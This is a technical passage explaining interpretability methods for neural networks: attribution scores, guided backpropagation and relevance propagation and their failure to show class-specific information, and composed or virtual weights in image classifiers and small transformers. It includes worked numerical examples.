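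Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the artificial zero embedding. To score a prompt token, they divide the probability of the response given the full prompt by its probability when that token is unknown, then take the logarithm. They compute the second probability by trying every vocabulary token in that position and averaging the resulting response probabilities, weighted by how well each token fits the rest of the prompt. Suppose the actual token has weight 0.5 and gives the response a probability of 0.8, while two alternatives have weights 0.3 and 0.2 and give it probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.48, so the score is ln(0.8/0.48), or about 0.51.

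This calculation uses only real text as input, and it requires the model's token probabilities but not gradients. Its scores mean something different from IG scores. If the rest of the prompt makes a token almost certain, with a weight of 0.99 for instance, removing that token loses hardly any information, so its score is close to zero even if replacing it with another word would change the response completely.

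## Changing the backward pass: deconvolution, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation

Backpropagation follows the chain rule exactly, and the resulting gradient maps are often noisy. Several methods still work backward from output to input but change the rule applied at each layer. They also produce a heatmap over pixels or tokens, but its values are no longer derivatives, so their meaning depends on each method's rule.

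### Three rules for a ReLU

Call the sum that enters a ReLU in the forward pass s, and the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass r. In the formulas of Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, three methods differ only in when the ReLU passes r on:

- The plain gradient passes r on if s is positive.
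- The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, passes r on if r is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes r on only if both are positive.

Otherwise the ReLU passes on zero. Four neurons cover all the cases:

| Sum s | Signal r | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

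In network A at (3, 1), both hidden neurons receive a signal of 1 from the output. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation block the signal at h2 because its sum is −2, so they give (1, −1). The deconvnet passes both signals, which cancel to (0, 0). In network B, both sums and both signals are positive, so all three methods give (1, −1). The deconvnet therefore lacks implementation invariance.

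Guided backpropagation matches the gradient here only because every signal is positive. If we explain −y instead of y, both signals turn negative and guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) for either network, although the gradient is (−1, 1). Wang and colleagues call this failure to show negative influence a clear drawback of guided backpropagation and the deconvnet. Blocking negative signals also means that the map of a difference between two logits can differ from the difference between their separate maps. For example, a neuron with a signal of 3 for "dog" and 4 for "wolf" appears in both separate maps, but its signal for "dog" minus "wolf" is −1, which is blocked.

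### What the rules were for

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the deconvnet to find out what excites a hidden neuron, not to explain a class score. They ran an image through the network, set every activation in a layer except one to zero, and passed that activation back down to the pixels. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window, so they recorded the position of each maximum in a "switch" and put the signal back there. They then applied the ReLU to the signal and multiplied it by the transpose of the forward weights.

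For each channel, they did this with the nine strongest activations across a set of photographs. The image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but their projections all showed grass in the background. The projections also showed artefacts in the second layer of an earlier network, caused by the coarse spacing of its first-layer filters. A version with smaller, more closely spaced filters classified images better.

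Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by sliding a grey square over the photographs. The activity of a channel dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in its projection. But in a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to text on the car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. So a projection can correctly show what excites a neuron without showing what most affects the class score.

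Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), after building a network without max-pooling. The network therefore had no switches, which record the position of the maximum in each pooling region. Without them, the deconvnet gave no sharp, recognisable pictures of what neurons in the higher layers respond to. Guided backpropagation did, because the pattern of active ReLUs supplied the image information that the switches had carried. The researchers acknowledged that neither method computes a true gradient.

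### Sharp pictures that ignore the class

Nie and colleagues applied the three rules to a photograph of a tabby cat, using VGG-16, a convolutional classifier with 16 layers of weights. The gradient map changed greatly with the choice of logit. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps were much cleaner, but they hardly changed with the logit, even for randomly chosen classes.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image patch points in the direction (1, 0) and activates three neurons with weights (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The backward pass gives these neurons the signals 1, 1 and −1 for one class, and 1, −1 and 1 for another. The gradients are then (1, 1.41) and (1, −1.41), which are 109 degrees apart. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals and gives (1.71, 0.71) and (1.71, −0.71), which are only 45 degrees apart and both closer to the patch's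 direction. The remaining neurons all have weights that resemble the patch, so adding those weights tends to reproduce it.

Nie and colleagues analyzed a network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. They proved that with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever logit the user selects. In the same network, the gradient and the deconvnet produce random noise. Adding max-pooling makes the deconvnet behave like guided backpropagation, because the largest value in a window usually comes from a neuron whose weighted sum of inputs is positive. This is consistent with Springenberg and colleagues' finding that the deconvnet worked poorly without pooling.

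The small windows of convolutional layers also matter, because a small patch takes fewer filters to reproduce. In random networks, guided backpropagation gave a clearer picture with 64 convolutional filters than with 70,000 fully connected neurons.

Training changes the result because the early filters learn to respond to edges and remove patches without them, leaving a partial copy of the image in which outlines stand out. Nie and colleagues found that guided maps looked almost the same whether the last, fully connected layers had trained or random weights. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The guided and deconvnet maps barely changed, while the gradient map changed a lot. This test is better evidence against the guided and deconvnet maps than for the gradient map, since a noisy map can also change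 a lot for reasons unrelated to the class.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output score itself. Each neuron divides its score, called its relevance, among its inputs. Let z_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, that is, the activation of i times the weight between them. Let z_j be the sum of all contributions to j plus its bias. The epsilon rule is

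R_i = Σ_j [z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] · R_j

where R is relevance and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by values near zero. The activation function passes relevance on unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the underlying idea as conservation: the relevances in every layer add up to the output logit. Biases and ε absorb part of the total, so the scores of the inputs alone may add up to something else.

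In network A at (3, 1), the output of 2 comes entirely from h1. The contributions to h1 are 3 and −1, so with a negligible ε the inputs receive (3, −1). In network B, h1 contributes 4 to the output, h2 contributes 8 and the output bias contributes −10. Passing 4 down through h1 gives the inputs (6, −2). Passing 8 down through h2 gives them (−3, 1) and assigns the other 10 to the bias of h2, so the inputs again receive (3, −1) in total.

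This matches gradient times input. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites proofs that the two are equal in networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. The epsilon rule therefore does have implementation invariance in such networks when ε is negligible. But with ε = 0.5, it gives about (1.92, −0.64) for network A and (1.58, −0.53) for network B.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write z⁺ for the size of a positive contribution and z⁻ for the size of a negative one, with zero where the sign is different, and split the bias b in the same way. Without its small stabilising term, the formula in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) is

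R_i = Σ_j [α · z_ij⁺ / (Σ_k z_kj⁺ + b_j⁺) − β · z_ij⁻ / (Σ_k z_kj⁻ + b_j⁻)] · R_j

Users choose α and β so that α − β = 1, which makes the rule conserve relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule uses only positive contributions.

Under this positive-contributions rule, h1 in network A receives the whole output of 2 and passes it all to x1, because x2 contributes negatively. The result is (2, 0). In network B, the positive contributions to the output are 4 and 8, so h1 receives a third of the 2, or 0.67, and h2 receives 1.33. h1 passes all of its 0.67 to x1. The positive contributions to h2 are 1 from x2 and 10 from the bias, so x2 receives 1.33/11 = 0.12 and the bias receives the remaining 1.21. The result is (0.67, 0.12).

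| Rule at (3, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Deconvnet | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| LRP, epsilon rule, negligible ε | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (2, 0) | (0.67, 0.12) |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | (8, −4) | (0, −0.85) |

With α = 2 and β = 1, the scores for network A add up to 4 instead of 2. The total is conserved only if each neuron has both positive and negative contributions, and nothing contributes negatively to network A's output.

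### Defect or information about mechanism

Under the axiom of implementation invariance, these differences are a defect, because networks A and B give the same output for every input near (3, 1). But a user may want to know how a network arrives at its output, and the two networks do that differently. The neuron h2 is inactive in network A but active in network B, where x2 excites it.

The reply works for the hidden neurons. In network B, the positive-contributions rule gives h1 and h2 relevances of 0.67 and 1.33, a ratio of one to two. Ablation gives the same ratio, since setting h1 to zero lowers the output by 4 and setting h2 to zero lowers it by 8. But a reader who saw only the input map, (0.67, 0.12), could not infer that h2 was active, and could easily take the positive score for x2 to mean that raising x2 raises the output, when in fact raising x2 lowers it.

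The input map also depends on an arbitrary constant. Network B adds 10 inside h2 and subtracts 10 at the output. If we replace both tens with 100, the output stays the same wherever x1 − x2 is at most 10, but the map at (3, 1) shrinks to about (0.08, 0.02), because the rule includes the positive bias but not the negative one that cancels it. The input map is therefore defective, but the relevances of hidden neurons can be useful evidence about mechanism. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through a network, which can differ even when the heatmaps look alike.

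### Why positive rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues identified a more general problem with the positive-contributions rule, which multiplies the relevances at each layer by a matrix of non-negative shares. Repeating this multiplication can make the relevances for different classes nearly identical. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second passes on 0.4 and 0.6. If one class starts with relevances (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), they become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) one layer down, and (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48) two layers down. The gap between the classes shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size at each layer and is about 0.002 after five layers.

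Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Changing the class can then only rescale the map, and software usually removes the scale before displaying it. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. If two columns are at right angles, their neurons pass relevance to separate neurons below, so their signals never mix. For this reason, the product converges more slowly across an image for convolutional layers with small windows than for fully connected layers.

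Sixt and colleagues tested the effect in real networks by comparing maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. The converging methods produced almost identical maps for both classes. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the absolute differences between the two normalised maps added up to less than 0.0004. When the researchers started the backward pass from random vectors instead of class scores, nearly all the modified rules brought the vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). They suggest that users had overlooked the problem because most images in the standard datasets show only one kind of object.

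Negative relevance can prevent the collapse, but some rules that include it still converge, such as the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Much larger values avoided convergence but made the maps noisy. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline, did not converge because positive and negative relevance affect each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it converged. The epsilon rule with a negligible ε also avoids the collapse, as do the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and methods such as SHAP that only change the input. These methods may still be unreliable in other ways.

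The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its second ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, but the method still loses class information for the reason Nie and colleagues gave. Sarpong and Commey use guided backpropagation as their example of a modified rule that fails randomisation checks.

Two common fixes do not remove the cause of the problem. The first uses the epsilon rule for the last, fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, changing the class then changed the brightness of whole regions of the map but not the details within them. The second subtracts the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. The result is more class-specific, but it still relies on two maps that are nearly the same.

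### A newer reading of the same maps

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes one explanation for how guided backpropagation and the positive-contributions rule behave. Both methods discard terms that point away from the current activations, so the signal becomes more like the activations at each layer and resembles the input at the input layer. On this view, the map shows which input information reaches the decision, not a score for each pixel.

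Zheng and colleagues tested the idea against the two older theories. Nie and colleagues had assumed normally distributed weights, but weights drawn evenly from a ring reproduced the image about as well. The important property was that no direction was more likely than another. Zheng and colleagues also deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They take this as evidence against the rank-one account, which in their reading predicts that no change to the top layers affects the map. The test is less decisive than they suggest, because deleting nearly all connections can leave zero columns or columns at right angles, which the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes.

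If a map is treated as information rather than a score, it can be fed back into the network. Zheng and colleagues did this with guided maps for a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 92.47% accuracy. They divided the images into two groups by whether the map alone led to much the same decision as the original image. Errors were more common in the group where the decisions differed. Guided maps might therefore help flag likely errors, though this evidence comes from one small network.

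*Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) changes the network before propagating relevance. It rewrites each ReLU as ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b and carries the two terms separately, so that the network becomes the difference of two networks without negative weights. For h2 in network A at (3, 1), a is 1 and b is 3. The activation is 0, but both terms are 3, which preserves information that the ReLU would have erased. On VGG-16, this version of LRP was the least sensitive to small input changes of the methods compared.

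In the same comparison, guided backpropagation scored highest of the existing methods at placing attribution on the labelled object, with 0.632 against 0.554 for integrated gradients and 0.425 for a random map. But when a photograph contains one main object, a map that partially copies the image and emphasises outlines can score well on such a measure even if it doesn't depend on the class.

### What transformers require

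The original LRP rules assume that a layer adds up weighted inputs, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. A head multiplies the values, which carry information from other tokens, by attention weights computed from the same tokens. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, 12 in total. Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem, because it subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their spread, so doubling all the numbers leaves its output unchanged. The gradient times input scores for this step therefore add up to zero, apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant.

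One solution, which Ali and colleagues published in 2022, freezes the attention pattern and the normalisation statistics computed for the current input. Both steps are then linear, and relevance passes through attention only via the value vectors. However, the map no longer explains why an attention head attended to particular tokens. If a name early in the text determines which tokens the head attends to but contributes nothing to the value vectors it copies, the name receives no relevance through that head.

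AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues (2024), also passes relevance through the softmax and the multiplication that produces the attention pattern, so the name can receive a score. To conserve relevance, such a rule has to divide the 6 in the example between the two factors, for instance 3 each. MLP layers also need a rule, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations used LRP only inside attention blocks and left out the redistribution through the MLP's activation function.

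Newer work has made these rules easier to apply. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes AttnLRP as gradient times input with altered derivatives at the nonlinearities, attention and normalisation, so one backward pass is enough. A method called RelP uses the same altered derivatives to score hidden units instead of tokens. DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), works on the graph of elementary operations that software already builds to compute derivatives. It is designed so that researchers don't have to write new rules for each architecture.

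There is some evidence that freezing attention gives better localisation than differentiating through it. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that on ViT-B/16, an image transformer, replacing the frozen attention pattern with the full gradient through the attention block lowered a localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. The comparison used settings chosen for good localisation, and it tested the ordinary gradient, not AttnLRP's conserving rules.

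## Composing weights to picture a deep neuron

Gradient and relevance maps describe one input at a time, whereas a picture made only from a network's weights would describe a hidden neuron in general. Such a picture is easy to draw for a first-layer neuron. For a deeper neuron, researchers multiply the weights along every path from a pixel to the neuron and add up the products. The sums are called composed weights, though some authors call them expanded or virtual weights. This method leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers, which causes many of its failures.

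### Adding up first-layer pictures

Lee and colleagues pictured a second-layer neuron as a weighted sum of first-layer filters, which are the weights of the first-layer neurons drawn as small images. If the rows of a matrix W are these filters and v lists the second-layer neuron's weights, the picture is v'W, where v' is v written as a row.

Suppose two filters cover the same patch of 3 by 3 pixels, one with weights of 1 down the left column and the other with weights of 1 along the top row. If a second-layer neuron connects to both with a weight of 0.8, its picture looks like a corner, with 1.6 in the top left pixel, 0.8 in the rest of the left column and top row, and zero elsewhere.

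Lee and colleagues made such pictures for 200 second-layer neurons and placed each one beside the filters most strongly connected to that neuron. They saw contours, corners and junctions. The method suited their network because most of its second-layer weights were very small and only a few were strongly positive or negative. They also gave the network drawings of angles, varying the orientation of the two lines. The four neurons they show in detail responded most when the angle lined up with the filters most strongly connected to them.

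Such a test captures the effect of the biases, which composed weights leave out. Suppose each first-layer neuron in the 3 by 3 example has an activation of 1 when its edge is present and 0 otherwise. The second-layer neuron responds to either edge alone if its bias is −0.5, but only to both edges together if its bias is −1. The picture shows the same corner in both cases, but only the neuron with a bias of −1 is a corner detector.

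### When the picture matches the gradient

Erhan and colleagues worked out how the picture relates to a gradient. They took a second-layer neuron whose input is

h(x) = v'·sigmoid(Wx)

where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let s = sigmoid(Wx) be the first-layer activations. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), so the chain rule gives

∂h/∂x = v'·diag(s(1 − s))·W

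The matrix diag(s(1 − s)) multiplies each filter by its neuron's slope. If the first-layer neurons are not saturated, their slopes are similar, and the gradient points in roughly the same direction as v'W.

The slope is 0.25 when the sum entering a neuron is 0, about 0.20 when it is 1 and about 0.018 when it is 4. For two filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) with v = (1, 1), the composed weights are (1, 1). When the sums are 0 and 1, the gradient is (0.25, 0.20), which points in nearly the same direction as the composed weights. When the sums are 0 and 4, the gradient is (0.25, 0.018), so its second component is close to zero.

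In a ReLU network, a neuron's slope is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so composed weights equal the gradient only at inputs where every neuron along the paths is active.

Erhan and colleagues had three objections to the method. It offers no clear way to choose automatically how many filters to keep at each layer, and they call their own choice of 100 subjective. Keeping only the strongest connections can mislead, because it ignores the other neurons in the layer below. If a neuron has one weight of 1 and fifty weights of 0.1 on nearly identical filters, the fifty small weights together count for five times as much as the large one. Finally, the method bypasses the nonlinearity between the layers, which may be an important part of the model. When they compared pictures of second-layer neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits, the weighted sum seemed to recover only parts of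 the patterns that activation maximisation found. They judged this by eye because they had no objective measure.

### Expanded weights in an image classifier

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Visualizing Weights*. To compute "expanded weights", they usually make a copy of the network, ignore each nonlinear operation or replace it with the closest linear one, and take gradients through the result. In a linear network, the derivative of one neuron with respect to an earlier one is the same for every input. It equals the product of the weights along each path between the two neurons, summed over all paths. Ordinary automatic differentiation software can therefore do the multiplication, and the researcher doesn't need to know how the network stores its weights.

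Expanding the weights sometimes reveals a simple pattern. Channel 208 in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer gets its strongest connections from several neurons that distinguish black-and-white patches from coloured ones. Their joint purpose is hard to see from those connections, but when Voss and colleagues expanded the weights one layer further back, they found that the channel responds to an absence of colour in the centre of its window. Expanded weights also help researchers skip bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels into a few to save computation and whose neurons are often polysemantic.

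In channel 345 of the same layer, expansion hides the pattern. This channel detects boundaries between finely textured and smooth regions, whichever side the texture is on. It receives input from neurons that each detect one direction of change. Texture on the left excites a neuron for "texture left, smooth right" and inhibits a neuron for "smooth left, texture right". If those effects are 1 and −1, and both neurons connect to the boundary detector with a weight of 1, the expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0. Fine texture then seems to have no effect on the boundary detector, although it strongly affects the neurons that feed it. In the real network, the two effects do not cancel because a ReLU sets the inhibited neuron's output to zero.

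Small weights also remain a problem. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights and say they do not know how much the many small ones contribute. They also try factorising the weights, which summarises many connections with a few shared components. But for a boundary detector, the basic version puts both directions of change into one component.

### The same function with different composed weights

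Networks A and B show how little composed weights can reveal about a function. In both, the weights of h1 are (1, −1) and those of h2 are (−1, 1). The output weights are 1 and 1 in network A, so its composed weights are

1·(1, −1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (0, 0)

In network B the output weights are 2 and 1, which gives

2·(1, −1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (1, −1)

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Composed weights | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
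| Gradient at (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient at (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Composing weights fails for network A as it did for the boundary detector. The composed weights suggest that neither input matters, although the output depends on both. They apply only when h1 and h2 are both active, which never happens in network A. In network B, both neurons are active at (3, 1), so the composed weights equal the gradient there. At (1, 3), where h1 is off, they have the wrong sign for both inputs.

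The size of a composed weight can mislead as well. Write d for x1 − x2 again and consider a third network:

y = 6·ReLU(d) − 4·ReLU(−d) + 5·ReLU(10 − d) − 50

When d is at most 10, this is also |x1 − x2|. For d = 2 the terms are 12, 0, 40 and −50, which add up to 2. The composed weights are (5, −5), five times those of network B. Other choices of the numbers can give any multiple of (1, −1), so we can learn little about the function from a zero or a large value until we know which neurons are active.

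Voss and colleagues suggest three remedies, which all work by bringing inputs back into the analysis. One can find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, take the gradient at a particular example, or sort the gradients from many examples into major cases. For network A, the largest derivative of y with respect to x1 is 1, and sorting the gradients gives two cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which together describe the function well.

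### Virtual weights in a transformer

Transformers seem better suited to composing weights in this way. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers read from it, so the direct connection between two units contains no ReLU, however many layers lie between them. If one unit writes along vector a and a later unit reads along vector b, the virtual weight between them is the dot product a·b, apart from the effect of layer normalisation.

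Virtual weights are hard to interpret because all the units share the same stream. Suppose a stream has two dimensions and carries three unrelated signals, along unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. A unit that reads one signal therefore has a virtual weight of −0.5 on each of the other two, even if training did not favor a connection between them.

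Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had suggested that they were common, because many of the model's virtual weights linked units that were never active together across millions of tokens. But nobody had identified a specific interference weight in a trained transformer and measured how much it harmed the model's predictions.

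Turner and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to make this possible. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out layer normalisation so that each path would be a fixed product of matrices. They also replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a trained substitute whose 4,096 units (called features) are meant to be easier to interpret. They added back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder does not reproduce, without interpreting it, so the modified model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

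The original network has 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every virtual weight produces about 331 million. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, 5,120 in total, and the counts follow from multiplying the number of units at each end:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Inputs to output logits | 21.0 |
| Inputs to transcoder features | 21.0 |
| Transcoder features to output logits | 16.8 |
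| Inputs to output logits, through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Inputs to transcoder features, through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs to the attention scores of four heads | 104.9 |

These numbers cannot vary independently, because each is a product of matrices that pass through the same 256 dimensions.

### A weight for a word that never comes

In one example, the model is completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", and the correct token after "IN" is "E". The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". But all three score "E" fairly high, so it has the highest total when the scores are added.

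The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain this mismatch.

Turner and colleagues measure two things about such a weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it. For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, the formula is

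effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s² · p(1 − p)]

where s is the activity of the source (1 if the token is present and 0 if not), p is the probability the model gives to the target token, and the average covers all positions in a large body of text. Suppose the source token makes up one position in a thousand. A weight of 2 to a target with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0000002. A weight of 0.5 to a target with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.00002, a hundred times more, although the weight is four times smaller.

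The other measure, helpfulness, is the average increase in the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability) when the weight is removed. For one occurrence of the source token, removing w changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − exp(−w)))

plus w if the target is the correct next token. The logarithm is negative when w is positive. A positive weight to a token that never comes next therefore always does harm, because removing it always lowers the loss.

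Even a helpful weight raises the loss much of the time. With w = 0.5 and p = 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.42 when the target is correct and lowers it by 0.08 when it is not. If the target is correct one time in five, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.02 on average, so the weight is helpful overall. Because these effects mostly cancel, it takes a lot of text to determine whether a weight is helpful. Turner and colleagues averaged over a billion tokens for each weight in their random samples.

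### Large weights, effective weights and helpful weights

The "utions" weight was harmful, and its effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Among the weights from "IN", "T" was the most effective and "E" the second most, followed by other upper-case endings that can plausibly follow "IN".

Some large weights are interference, but others are helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the first bytes of Chinese characters. These weights are also among its most helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script ones down the list, though some harmful weights stayed near the top among the helpful ones.

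A third feature responds to line breaks in lists of program declarations. Attention to earlier code excites it, and strong negative weights from spaces and similar tokens stop it from activating in other places. Its weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Its largest positive weights from the input come from token positions, but the feature also receives position information through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount that is too small to activate it. Looking only at the largest positive weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature depends on where a token stands in the text.

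In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, so effectiveness alone could not separate them there.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats (about 0.07 on their plotted curve). Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more. Removing 99% left about as many weights as the original model has parameters and made the model's predictions much worse.

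This is a considerable reduction, but the network is still not readable. The larger cut leaves 15% of the weights, or about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Better selection is unlikely to help much, because 47.6% of a sample of 7,765 weights had a positive average helpfulness. Many of those contribute almost nothing, however. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. They warn that removing many weights at once may have effects that the individual measurements miss.

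They suspect that the problem comes more from the units than from the method of selecting weights. A description in terms of parts of speech or languages, for instance, might need fewer connections than one in terms of individual tokens. Their model was also tiny and still improving when training stopped, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. The "utions" weight is firmer evidence, because one case is enough to show that a large virtual weight can be useless.

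### Candidates from weights, checks from activity

One practical response is to use weights to suggest an explanation and then test it. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this with WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features by listing tokens. WeightLens first finds the tokens whose virtual weights to a feature are exceptionally large, which for the small language model GPT-2 means at least four standard deviations from the mean. It then finds earlier features with exceptionally large weights to the same feature and adds their tokens to the candidates. Finally, it runs the candidates through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature.

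Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that these descriptions match or exceed those of existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens in any context. The final check removes tokens like the Arabic ones in Turner and colleagues' example, because they would not activate a feature for French. It can't add tokens that the search for large weights missed. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone can mislead for features that depend on context, such as the one for line breaks in code, and they use a separate method based on activity for these. WeightLens can also list the output tokens that a feature promotes, but it has no comparable check for them.

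### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

Other researchers have tried to build networks whose weights are easier to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied bilinear MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs and there is no ReLU. Any output of such a layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs:

y = Σ_ij Q_ij · x_i · x_j

The matrix Q comes directly from the weights, and nothing has to be ignored or made linear.

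A bilinear layer can't compute |x1 − x2|, but it can compute the square of the difference. One hidden unit, (x1 − x2)·(x1 − x2), is enough. A layer with three hidden units can compute the same function as x1·x1 − 2·x1·x2 + x2·x2. If we split the middle term equally between the two orders of x1 and x2, both layers have the same matrix:

Q = [1, −1; −1, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A quadratic function has only one such symmetric matrix. So, for a single bilinear layer, two implementations of the same function can't have different composed weights, as networks A and B do.

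We can split Q into eigenvectors, which are input directions that each contribute to the output separately. Here only (1, −1), scaled to length 1, matters, and its eigenvalue is 2. The input (3, 1) has a component of 2/√2 along this direction. Squaring that component and multiplying by the eigenvalue gives 4, the correct output. Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often captured interpretable structure in image classifiers and small language models. They also used weights alone to construct adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a classifier.

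The method requires a network trained with bilinear layers, so it doesn't explain an ordinary ReLU network. The descriptions also grow quickly. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, one output has 307,720 distinct pairs of inputs, counting each pixel paired with itself. Two bilinear layers in a row multiply four inputs at a time, and a single matrix can no longer represent the result. In a transformer, bilinear layers would still share a narrow residual stream, so replacing the ReLU alone would not prevent interference weights.

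### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), keep the nonlinearities and reduce the number of connections instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the residual stream, and a reader has fewer paths to follow.

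They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that kept the loss below a chosen level when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted its training text equally well.

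The simplest circuit Gao and colleagues describe has 12 units and 9 connections, and decides whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task.

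Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers in Python needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues drew two predictions about the complete model from this explanation and confirmed both. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment can make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A very long nested list can make it use only one bracket, because the extra tokens dilute the average.

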